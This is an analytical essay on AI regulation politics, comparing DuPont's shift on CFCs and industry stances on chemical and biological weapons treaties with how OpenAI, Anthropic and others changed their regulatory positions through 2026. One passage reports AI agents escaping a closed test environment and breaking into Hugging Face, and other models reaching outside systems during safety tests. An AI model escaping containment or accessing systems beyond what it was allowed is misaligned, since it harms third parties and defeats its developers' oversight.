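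These results show that AI had become politically important, but they are weak evidence that fear of catastrophe decided the election. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of human extinction could give the same answer. Voters could also name several major factors, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The ballot measures are clearer evidence, since people voted on a specific restriction, but they concerned data centres rather than the safety of AI models.

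Voters' reasons may matter less to politicians than the belief that voters will reward action on AI. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also called for a pause in AI development. Anger about data centres can therefore bring a supporter of limits on frontier AI into Congress, even if many of his voters care mainly about the data centres.

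By early December, the incoming leaders' firmest promises were to investigate. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had promised to examine the administration and the chip company Nvidia after a scandal over chip sales to China. He had not said whether he supported a joint committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Several members had bills ready, with proposals ranging from mandatory shutdown switches to a ban on superintelligence, but members disagreed over which approach to take.

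Proposals on electricity and rivalry with China were moving faster. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports, which would restrict China's access to American chips but not what American companies build.

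If President Trump vetoed a binding safety law, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. For a treaty, the president would first have to agree to one and submit it to the Senate, where it would also need 67 votes.

US states could act sooner. The Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, so a federal law that displaced state laws (pre-emption) would be unpopular unless it were strong. But states cannot bind China, and the US Constitution bars them from making treaties.

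### What officials believe

Public fear has less effect when officials fear something else. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release made AI widely known. Among Democrats, support for regulation rose by about 0.4 points on the survey's scale, after adjustment for differences such as age and education. Republicans were less supportive, but there was no clear difference in how much the two parties changed. This suggests that officials can change their minds about regulation within a year, even without a disaster. However, county and city officials do not compete with China, so national officials, who may fear falling behind it, might respond differently.

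National governments may give rivalry with other countries more weight than the public's concerns. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with President Biden's senior officials. They reported that the officials talked about misinformation and job losses, but that every decision was meant to keep China from winning the race. These conversations are better evidence than speeches but weaker than private records, since the officials knew they were talking to the press. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who said of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some people who invoke China sincerely fear it, while others want government contracts or lighter regulation.

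Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Most of these respondents were not officials, but politicians and their advisers often come from the same social class.

Simulation exercises give a rough idea of how people might act under pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators concluded that races between the teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The games are weak evidence about real governments, because the designers decided how dangerous racing would be and the players did not have to answer to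 voters or generals.

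## Why industries came to accept binding treaties

Governments that want to limit a technology usually have to ask the companies that make it whether the limit is feasible. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fought restrictions for about a decade, then supported an international limit in 1986. American chemical makers lobbied for a treaty that would send foreign inspectors into their plants. Drug companies resisted part of a similar inspection scheme for biological weapons, and the United States rejected the whole scheme in 2001.

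### What counts as a threat to a firm

A company suffers only a small part of the harm a dangerous product can do. In the earlier decision rule, its D is much smaller than a government's, so a shared danger affects its decisions mainly when the danger also threatens its income.

- Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. It cannot take more than the company owns, so a firm worth $100 billion loses no more by doing $10 trillion of damage than by doing $100 billion.
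- Loss of reputation can cost a company its customers before any law exists.
- Uneven rules force a company to meet different requirements in each state or country.
- Loss of export markets threatens a company whose government stays outside a treaty, if the members restrict trade with outsiders.
- Competitors who are not bound can go on selling what the company has had to give up.

A company that dislikes all regulation can still come to support an international treaty when rules differ between countries and some of its competitors aren't bound by them. Once it expects to face rules at home, it is better off if its foreign rivals face them too.

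### DuPont's losing defence of CFCs

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American capacity for making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and nearly a quarter of the world's. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont responded by asking Congress to wait two or three years for better science, warning that industries tied to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, and promising to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

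In 1975, before the federal government acted, the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put up to 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required warning labels, and the federal government then banned most aerosol uses. European governments did not impose a similar ban, so European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. Because of the U.S. ban, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with idle factories. For more than ten years, they could not raise the price of CFCs faster than inflation.

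In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to restrict other uses too. DuPont helped found a lobby group to oppose this, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, but the group was hardly needed, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It now stopped this research because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

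### Science, regulation and profit in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed. In September, just after the Alliance changed its position, DuPont announced its support for an international limit.

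The scientific evidence came before the decision and appeared in an internal study rather than a press release. But European producers had access to much the same science, and they acted later and did less. They accepted a limit only if it allowed some growth, and the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

The threat of regulation at home set DuPont apart. EPA officials said only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the director of the Alliance thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had already seen in the 1970s how much a purely American ban could help its European rivals.

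DuPont also expected to profit from substitutes, which it thought would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that a company sells 100 units of CFCs at a price of 1 and a 3% profit margin, earning 3. If a treaty forces customers to switch, the company might sell only 40 units of the substitute, but at a price of 7 and a 10% margin it would earn 28. It would need some of this to pay for new factories, which DuPont expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers had little reason to fight the change, since the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

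However, DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s, so the hope of profit does not explain why it changed its mind in 1986. Only regulation could create a market for the substitutes, which were more expensive, and by 1986 the ozone hole had made American rules probable. The substitutes also made an international rule attractive. In the decision rule, G, what a party gives up by restraining itself, had become negative for DuPont.

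Some observers suspected that DuPont wanted to replace CFCs because its patents had expired. DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe, and the timing supports them. Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, dates from the late 1920s, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original patents had expired decades earlier. Smith (1998) nevertheless interprets DuPont's whole CFC strategy from 1975 to 1995 as an attempt to create value for shareholders.

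### From the Montreal Protocol to the phase-out

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted a complete phase-out within ten. The treaty was therefore stricter than DuPont preferred but milder than the American rules the company feared. DuPont also made its support conditional on assurances from American officials that the text would give European producers no advantage.

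In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont stop making almost all CFCs, and the company announced on 24 March, within days of the report, that it would do so.

A DuPont manager, Dwight Bedsole, later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but DuPont had already decided in 1986 to base its future on CFC substitutes. Its head of external affairs also argued that if DuPont did not act, a competitor would announce a phase-out first and get the credit. DuPont made the announcement when it did because of the new evidence, and it needed only days because it had already made the commercial decision. In 1990 governments agreed to end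 CFC production by 2000.

DuPont got less than it had hoped for. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its new solvent, and Congress taxed the extra profit from CFCs as they became scarcer. Congress also limited HCFCs, a group of substitutes that damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do.

The substitutes also influenced later negotiations. DuPont had invested in HCFCs and in chlorine-free HFCs, while its British rival ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs. Falkner reports that most European governments then pressed for an early end to HCFCs and the United States resisted, nearly reversing their roles of the 1980s. He calls the companies' influence "technological power". Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so they depended on the producers to tell them how fast a phase-out could go.

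### Chemical makers and inspections of their own plants

During the First World War, part of the American chemical industry made poison gas, and it later helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using such weapons. By 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, supported a complete ban. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives three reasons. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred to help write the treaty rather than accept one written by others. They also remembered the public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War, and expected that opposing a ban would damage their image further.

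A ban needed inspections of ordinary factories. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. The industry's main worry was that inspectors would steal trade secrets. Its experts therefore took part in the talks and tested the inspection procedures in real plants. The final rules protect companies in several ways:

- A company and its government can agree in advance with the inspectorate which parts of a plant inspectors will see.
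- Under "managed access", the company can cover sensitive equipment, but its government has to offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions.
- For the most common listed chemicals, inspectors give 120 hours' notice and stay at most 24 hours.
- A government can reject individual inspectors before they enter the country.

In 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft mainly covered plants that handled certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies proposed that every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons be subject to random inspection, so that each would have only a small chance of a visit and foreign competitors would share the burden. The US government liked the idea at first, but later helped to narrow it because it would have opened some sensitive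 military sites to routine inspection.

### The price of staying outside

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts its members' trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. In 1997 it was about to take effect, and the Senate had not yet approved it. The chemical industry's trade association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, according to a White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. That was about 1% of the industry's exports, which exceeded $60 billion a year. The association had supported a ban since 1978, long before the treaty existed, so the trade limits explain why it lobbied so urgently in 1997 but not why it first favoured a ban.

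The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the companies supported the treaty because they hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Frederick Webber, the association's president, angrily rejected such claims at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He said the treaty would make other countries meet standards that American companies already met. A Commerce Department official added that the United States would keep its export controls on Iran and Libya even if they joined. Trade was still part of the attraction, since the Office of Technology Assessment had expected looser controls on sales to some members to give the industry a strong incentive to support the treaty.

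Smaller companies were divided. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical feared that an inspector could learn his company's process just from the layout of its equipment. The former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld had told the committee that large companies cope better with regulation, so regulation keeps smaller competitors out. But the treaty's exemptions spared most small firms. The government expected about 2,000 plants to file reports, and more than 90% of them would only have to state roughly how much they produced. It expected inspectors to make routine visits to about 40 plants a year. An association of 260 mostly small chemical makers also supported the treaty, according to *Business backs the CWC*.

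The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect (Congressional Research Service, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Enough other countries had already ratified the treaty that it would have taken effect even if the United States had refused to join.

### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, and borrowed many of the rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention. PhRMA, the main American drug makers' association, had supported the chemical treaty, so it was not hostile to arms control in general.

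PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists both accepted yearly declarations of relevant plants and investigations based on evidence of a violation, according to their joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier et al., 2000). PhRMA refused visits made without suspicion of a violation, because it thought their value did not justify the risk to trade secrets and companies' reputations. The Federation considered these visits essential. Seachrist reports that industry leaders also wrote to the Clinton administration to oppose "clarification visits", which would settle questions about a company's declaration.

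A biological secret can be easier to steal than a chemical one. A company can cover a valve, but a thief who gets a few living cells can grow more. Congress warned in a 1999 law that a single bacterial strain can represent a large part of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Chemical makers could also improve their image by opening their plants, whereas a vaccine maker that nobody suspected might look guilty once weapons inspectors arrived.

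On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol. In his speech (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), he said that inspectors could infer trade secrets even from a plant's capacity or layout. He also argued that the inspections would not work. The ingredients of chemical weapons are often toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them are few and recognisable. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be building such weapons.

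The United States was the only country to reject the protocol, according to *The Power of Prevention* (2001), and the talks collapsed. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

The drug companies' objections can explain only part of the US rejection. Mahley rejected even the declarations and investigations that PhRMA had accepted, and he also wanted to protect secret American research on defence against biological weapons. The change of president in January may also have played a part, although Mahley said the United States had raised the same concerns since 1995.

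### What separated acceptance from refusal

| | DuPont | Chemical makers | Drug companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales at stake | CFCs, replaced by dearer substitutes | None, since they no longer made the weapons | None, since they did not make the weapons |
| Secrets | Limits on output revealed little | Companies could hide most of them | A few cells could be worth billions |
| Rivals | Bound by the same limits | Bound and inspected | Bound, but visits mostly in low-risk countries |
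| If there was no agreement | Strict American rules | Lost exports and a worse image | Business as usual |

The last two lines of the table show the clearest difference between the industries. DuPont and the chemical makers expected to be worse off without a treaty, and both expected it to bind their competitors in ways that would help them. The protocol offered the drug companies no new product and no relief from a stricter law. American refusal also ended the talks, so no group of members could restrict trade with them. Having no weapons business to lose cannot have been enough to make an industry accept a treaty, because the drug companies had none either.

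Fear of the danger itself had the strongest effect where it could reduce a company's income. The ozone hole threatened DuPont's income through the EPA and the company's customers. Mahley called the threat of biological weapons "both real and growing" but rejected the protocol in the same speech. His rejection is a problem for Wasil and colleagues, who expect governments to allow more transparency in AI as the perceived risks grow.

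### Which conditions hold for AI developers

DuPont could replace CFCs with a product that did the same job. Similarly, an AI developer required to run safety tests or add safeguards can still sell a tested model to the same customers, perhaps at a higher price. Companies that already test heavily would gain an advantage over those that don't. But a cap on the size of training runs forbids the more capable model a company hoped to sell next, and leaves it with no substitute. CFCs were also an old product with thin profits, while investors value AI developers for their expected growth. Developers are therefore more likely to accept safety standards than a cap.

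A model's weights are more like a bacterial strain than a chemical plant, because a thief who takes one copy can make more. Inspectors could count chips or review safety records without access to the weights, much as chemical inspectors can check a plant while its most sensitive equipment stays covered. If developers reason as PhRMA did, they will accept declarations and post-incident investigations long before they accept routine access to their models.

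Denying market access to companies from countries outside a treaty could push AI companies to comply, but only if the member countries make up a large enough market. If complying everywhere would lower a developer's total profit by 10%, it would comply if it earned 20% of its profit in member countries, but leave those countries if it earned only 5% there. The chemical treaty put American companies at risk of losing markets because it was going ahead without the United States. An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out the leading developers and a large share of the world's customers, and the refusal might end it, as happened with the biological protocol.

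The threat of uneven rules at home is easier to create. CFC makers faced bills in a dozen American states, and AI developers may also face different laws in different states. That gives them a reason to want one national law, though a weak law that overrode the state laws would solve this problem as well as a strong one. DuPont needed an international treaty because its rivals abroad had profited from the American aerosol ban. An AI developer that fears Chinese competitors has the same reason to want a treaty, but it can also argue against any rules at all. DuPont had lost that argument in the 1970s, when its customers stopped buying CFCs for their sprays.

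## How AI companies' positions changed

In May 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, though it required no licence, and in September 2026 the company again asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic, its closest competitor, dropped a promise to pause its own work in February 2026 and called for much stricter laws in June. Both companies say they made their recent calls for regulation because the technology is growing more dangerous. But over the same months they faced new state laws and pressure from their own employees, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

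### Licensing in 2023 and SB 1047 in 2024

Six days after Altman testified, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers deployed their models. OpenAI also suggested limiting how fast the most capable models could improve each year. It wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold. Nobody was close to enacting any of this, so OpenAI risked little by proposing it. The EU's AI Act was much closer to becoming law, and TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken it.

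California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers over a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk of xAI said that California should probably pass it.

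Anthropic first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, mainly because it did not want the state to punish companies for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. After legislators narrowed that power, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company had not become more afraid of AI in those few weeks, so the concession explains its shift better than a change in threat perception does. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, also urged Newsom to sign. OpenAI continued to oppose the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

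### Europe's code and the first state laws

In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. According to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily let a federal institute test their models in exchange for federal protection from dozens of state AI laws. AI models had become more capable since Altman's testimony, so reduced danger cannot explain why OpenAI now wanted less regulation. The new administration's dislike of regulation is the likelier reason.

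Companies had less room to bargain in Europe, where the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025 whether or not companies agreed with them. The EU also published a code of practice that companies could sign as a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatures are weak evidence that the companies feared AI's risks, since Meta was still bound by the Act after refusing to sign.

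Later in 2025, California and New York passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported both laws. OpenAI first opposed California's, SB 53, but later pushed to toughen it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By July 2026, OpenAI was openly trying to shape laws in one state after another. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called this "reverse federalism". If enough states passed similar laws, they would amount to a national standard that Congress could adopt later.

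Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the strategy as a fallback after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation stalled. However, OpenAI also endorsed an Illinois bill that mandated independent audits, which California and New York had not required. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has often criticised OpenAI, said the endorsement pleasantly surprised him.

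### Anthropic drops one promise and asks for a stricter law

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version's introduction stresses that the risks to society depend on what many developers do. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors raced ahead. This rival threat led Anthropic to give up a voluntary restraint while it was still warning the public about AI.

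In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considered transparency laws the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 4 June, Anthropic proposed that leading developers prepare a coordinated way to slow or pause development. Six days later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which a government agency can keep on the ground until they meet its standards. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed governments and banks that spring.

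The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish its own view. Anthropic was less definite about who should be able to stop a dangerous model, and offered lawmakers several options.

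### Break-ins and pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents ran on OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached other organisations' systems during safety tests. It paused its external cybersecurity tests. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026), Anthropic resumed them with stronger isolation and live monitoring.

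OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. The cautious party in the race models described earlier is in the same position.

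In November, Anthropic also paused, postponing the main training of its next model until January at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted stronger protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that models behave as their developers intend. Smaller research projects continued. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart.

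### OpenAI's turn between July and September

On 15 July, days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned states against adding requirements to the common core of their laws and said they should leave highly technical reviews of AI models to federal experts. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, and endorsed four more California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI still preferred federal assessments, but it now wanted California to go ahead until Congress acted.

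Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also wanted companies to notify anyone whose protected systems their models had broken into without permission, a duty that closely fits the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the California bills, however. The legislature had already passed all four, and Stanciuc reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI could no longer affect the text, only whether Newsom signed the other two. Its call for a federal law was more significant, but OpenAI said little about how much power a regulator should have to stop a model.

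### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft bill

Three days after OpenAI's call, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed slowing AI progress in three stages, starting with independent evaluators inside each company. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate, and eventually other countries, including China, would join. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. None of this was binding, and neither was the White House accord that the leading developers signed later that month.

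On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

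Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft barred every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. This clause looks like a response to Anthropic's own experience. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, and in June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may therefore fear arbitrary government action as well as dangerous models.

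Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder and that Anthropic's business interests had won. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than a competing bill in the House. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that by 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

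Amodei set out five principles for legislation in a second essay on 30 November. They went further than the draft on every point in this table.

| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | An agency, possibly only through a court | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The responsible authority, under a clear procedure |
| Grounds | Inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
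| What they could stop | Deployment | Release or use | Release, training and internal use |
| State laws | Overridden only where a rigorous federal law applies | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Mostly free to be stricter |

Internal use matters because the summer's break-ins happened during testing, so a power to block only public release would have come too late. The draft's threshold is also high compared with those incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents developers had disclosed caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage.

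### A floor or a ceiling

The competing House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's framework, and would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The dispute mostly concerns pre-emption. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This kind of pre-emption makes the federal law a ceiling rather than a floor, which would let stricter state laws stand.

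Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's law gives them 72 hours. If Congress made the 15-day rule a ceiling on state requirements, New York's shorter deadline would no longer apply. If Congress made it a floor, developers would still have to report within 72 hours in New York and would in practice have to meet that deadline everywhere.

The AI industry has tried to limit how strictly states can regulate AI while adding little federal regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 19 November 2026, two weeks after the Democrats won Congress, Trahan released an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act to set minimum standards that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI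 to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had meanwhile drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks.

Uniform rules are one of the main attractions of a federal law for developers. A ceiling offers them in exchange for new duties, while a floor adds federal duties and leaves the state ones in place. Support for a floor is therefore better evidence that a company wants stricter rules than support for "a national standard", which can mean either.

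### The statements of 30 November

Amodei's second essay accepted minimum legal requirements. He also opposed any weakening of liability, so a company that complied with the new law could still have to pay for harm it caused by carelessness. The most unusual of his five principles would require a developer that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, giving human researchers time to study it first. The regulator could extend the wait.

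Anthropic began to test a similar rule on itself, but with a wait of only 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It wants everyone to accept a wait four to six times longer. A company that waited that long alone would soon be far behind, whereas a law would delay its American competitors just as much. For example, if a developer needs 120 days for each new model and waiting delays all its work, it completes six models in two years without a wait, five with a 14-day wait, and only three with a 75-day wait.

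A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity depends on the text chosen and how a model divides it into pieces, so developers would have to agree on both before comparing scores. The statement was less specific than OpenAI's September call because it proposed shared standards among developers and did not ask for a law.

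Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the companies as begging for limits. That description fits Amodei's essay well, but Hassabis endorsed a principle that few governments or companies would oppose.

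Alexandr Wang, whose work on deterring AI projects by sabotage is discussed earlier, is now Meta's chief AI officer. He published a warning in an essay on 22 November. VOA quotes him as saying he finds it hard to imagine that people could control an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, cited the essay in calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The essay did not commit Meta to either measure.

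### Those who did not move

Meta had opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code. In 2025 it also founded political groups to support state candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Wang's essay shows that one of Meta's senior leaders was worried, but it is weak evidence of a change in company policy. That policy depends mainly on Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

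Trade associations changed their positions least. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the governor of Connecticut in May 2026 to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association was still arguing for a single national standard at the end of November. Using its own assumptions, the association estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. A trade association has to speak for members that build no frontier models, so it has little to gain from rules on those models and may fear that regulators will extend the rules later.

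Investors have more to lose from a slowdown than from most safety tests. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light national rules. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November principles as an attempt to write rules that only large companies could afford.

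The bills that most threaten Nvidia would restrict its chip sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration allowed some of these sales in December 2025. By late November 2026, Nvidia was requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips were. It announced this shortly before Huang was due to testify in Congress about chip sales, so the threat of a stricter law explains the change better than any new fear of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three of the export bills, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave chip makers with most of the commercial loss.

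### Fear of their own models

The timing of the changes helps to test the explanations for them.

| Date | Change | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic accepts SB 1047 | Legislators narrowed the bill |
| March 2025 | OpenAI seeks relief from state laws | A new administration took office |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competitors kept advancing |
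| June 2026 | Anthropic wants power to block models | Its own model proved very good at hacking |
| September 2026 | OpenAI wants mandatory rules | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
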